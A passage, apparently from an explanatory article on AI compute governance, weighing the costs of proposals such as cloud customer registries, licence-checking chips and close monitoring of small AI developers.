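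Some proposals would also give governments considerable power. A shared database of cloud customers would show officials who was renting large amounts of computing power, including companies and research groups not suspected of any wrongdoing. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to propose that advanced chips be required to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae. This could let a government shut down a company's computing by refusing to renew the licence. Mueller's warning about centralised power applies much more strongly to such a licensing system than to a registry or a power meter.

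Monitoring small projects closely would also do harm. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised development could make AI less dependent on a few companies, and could let people contribute private data to training without handing it over. Small groups would also find it harder than Google or Microsoft to pay for taps, audits and resident evaluators. A government could avoid much of this harm by using the most intrusive tools only on developers with very large amounts of computing power, but it would then know much less about models that cross a fixed threshold but remain far behind the leaders.
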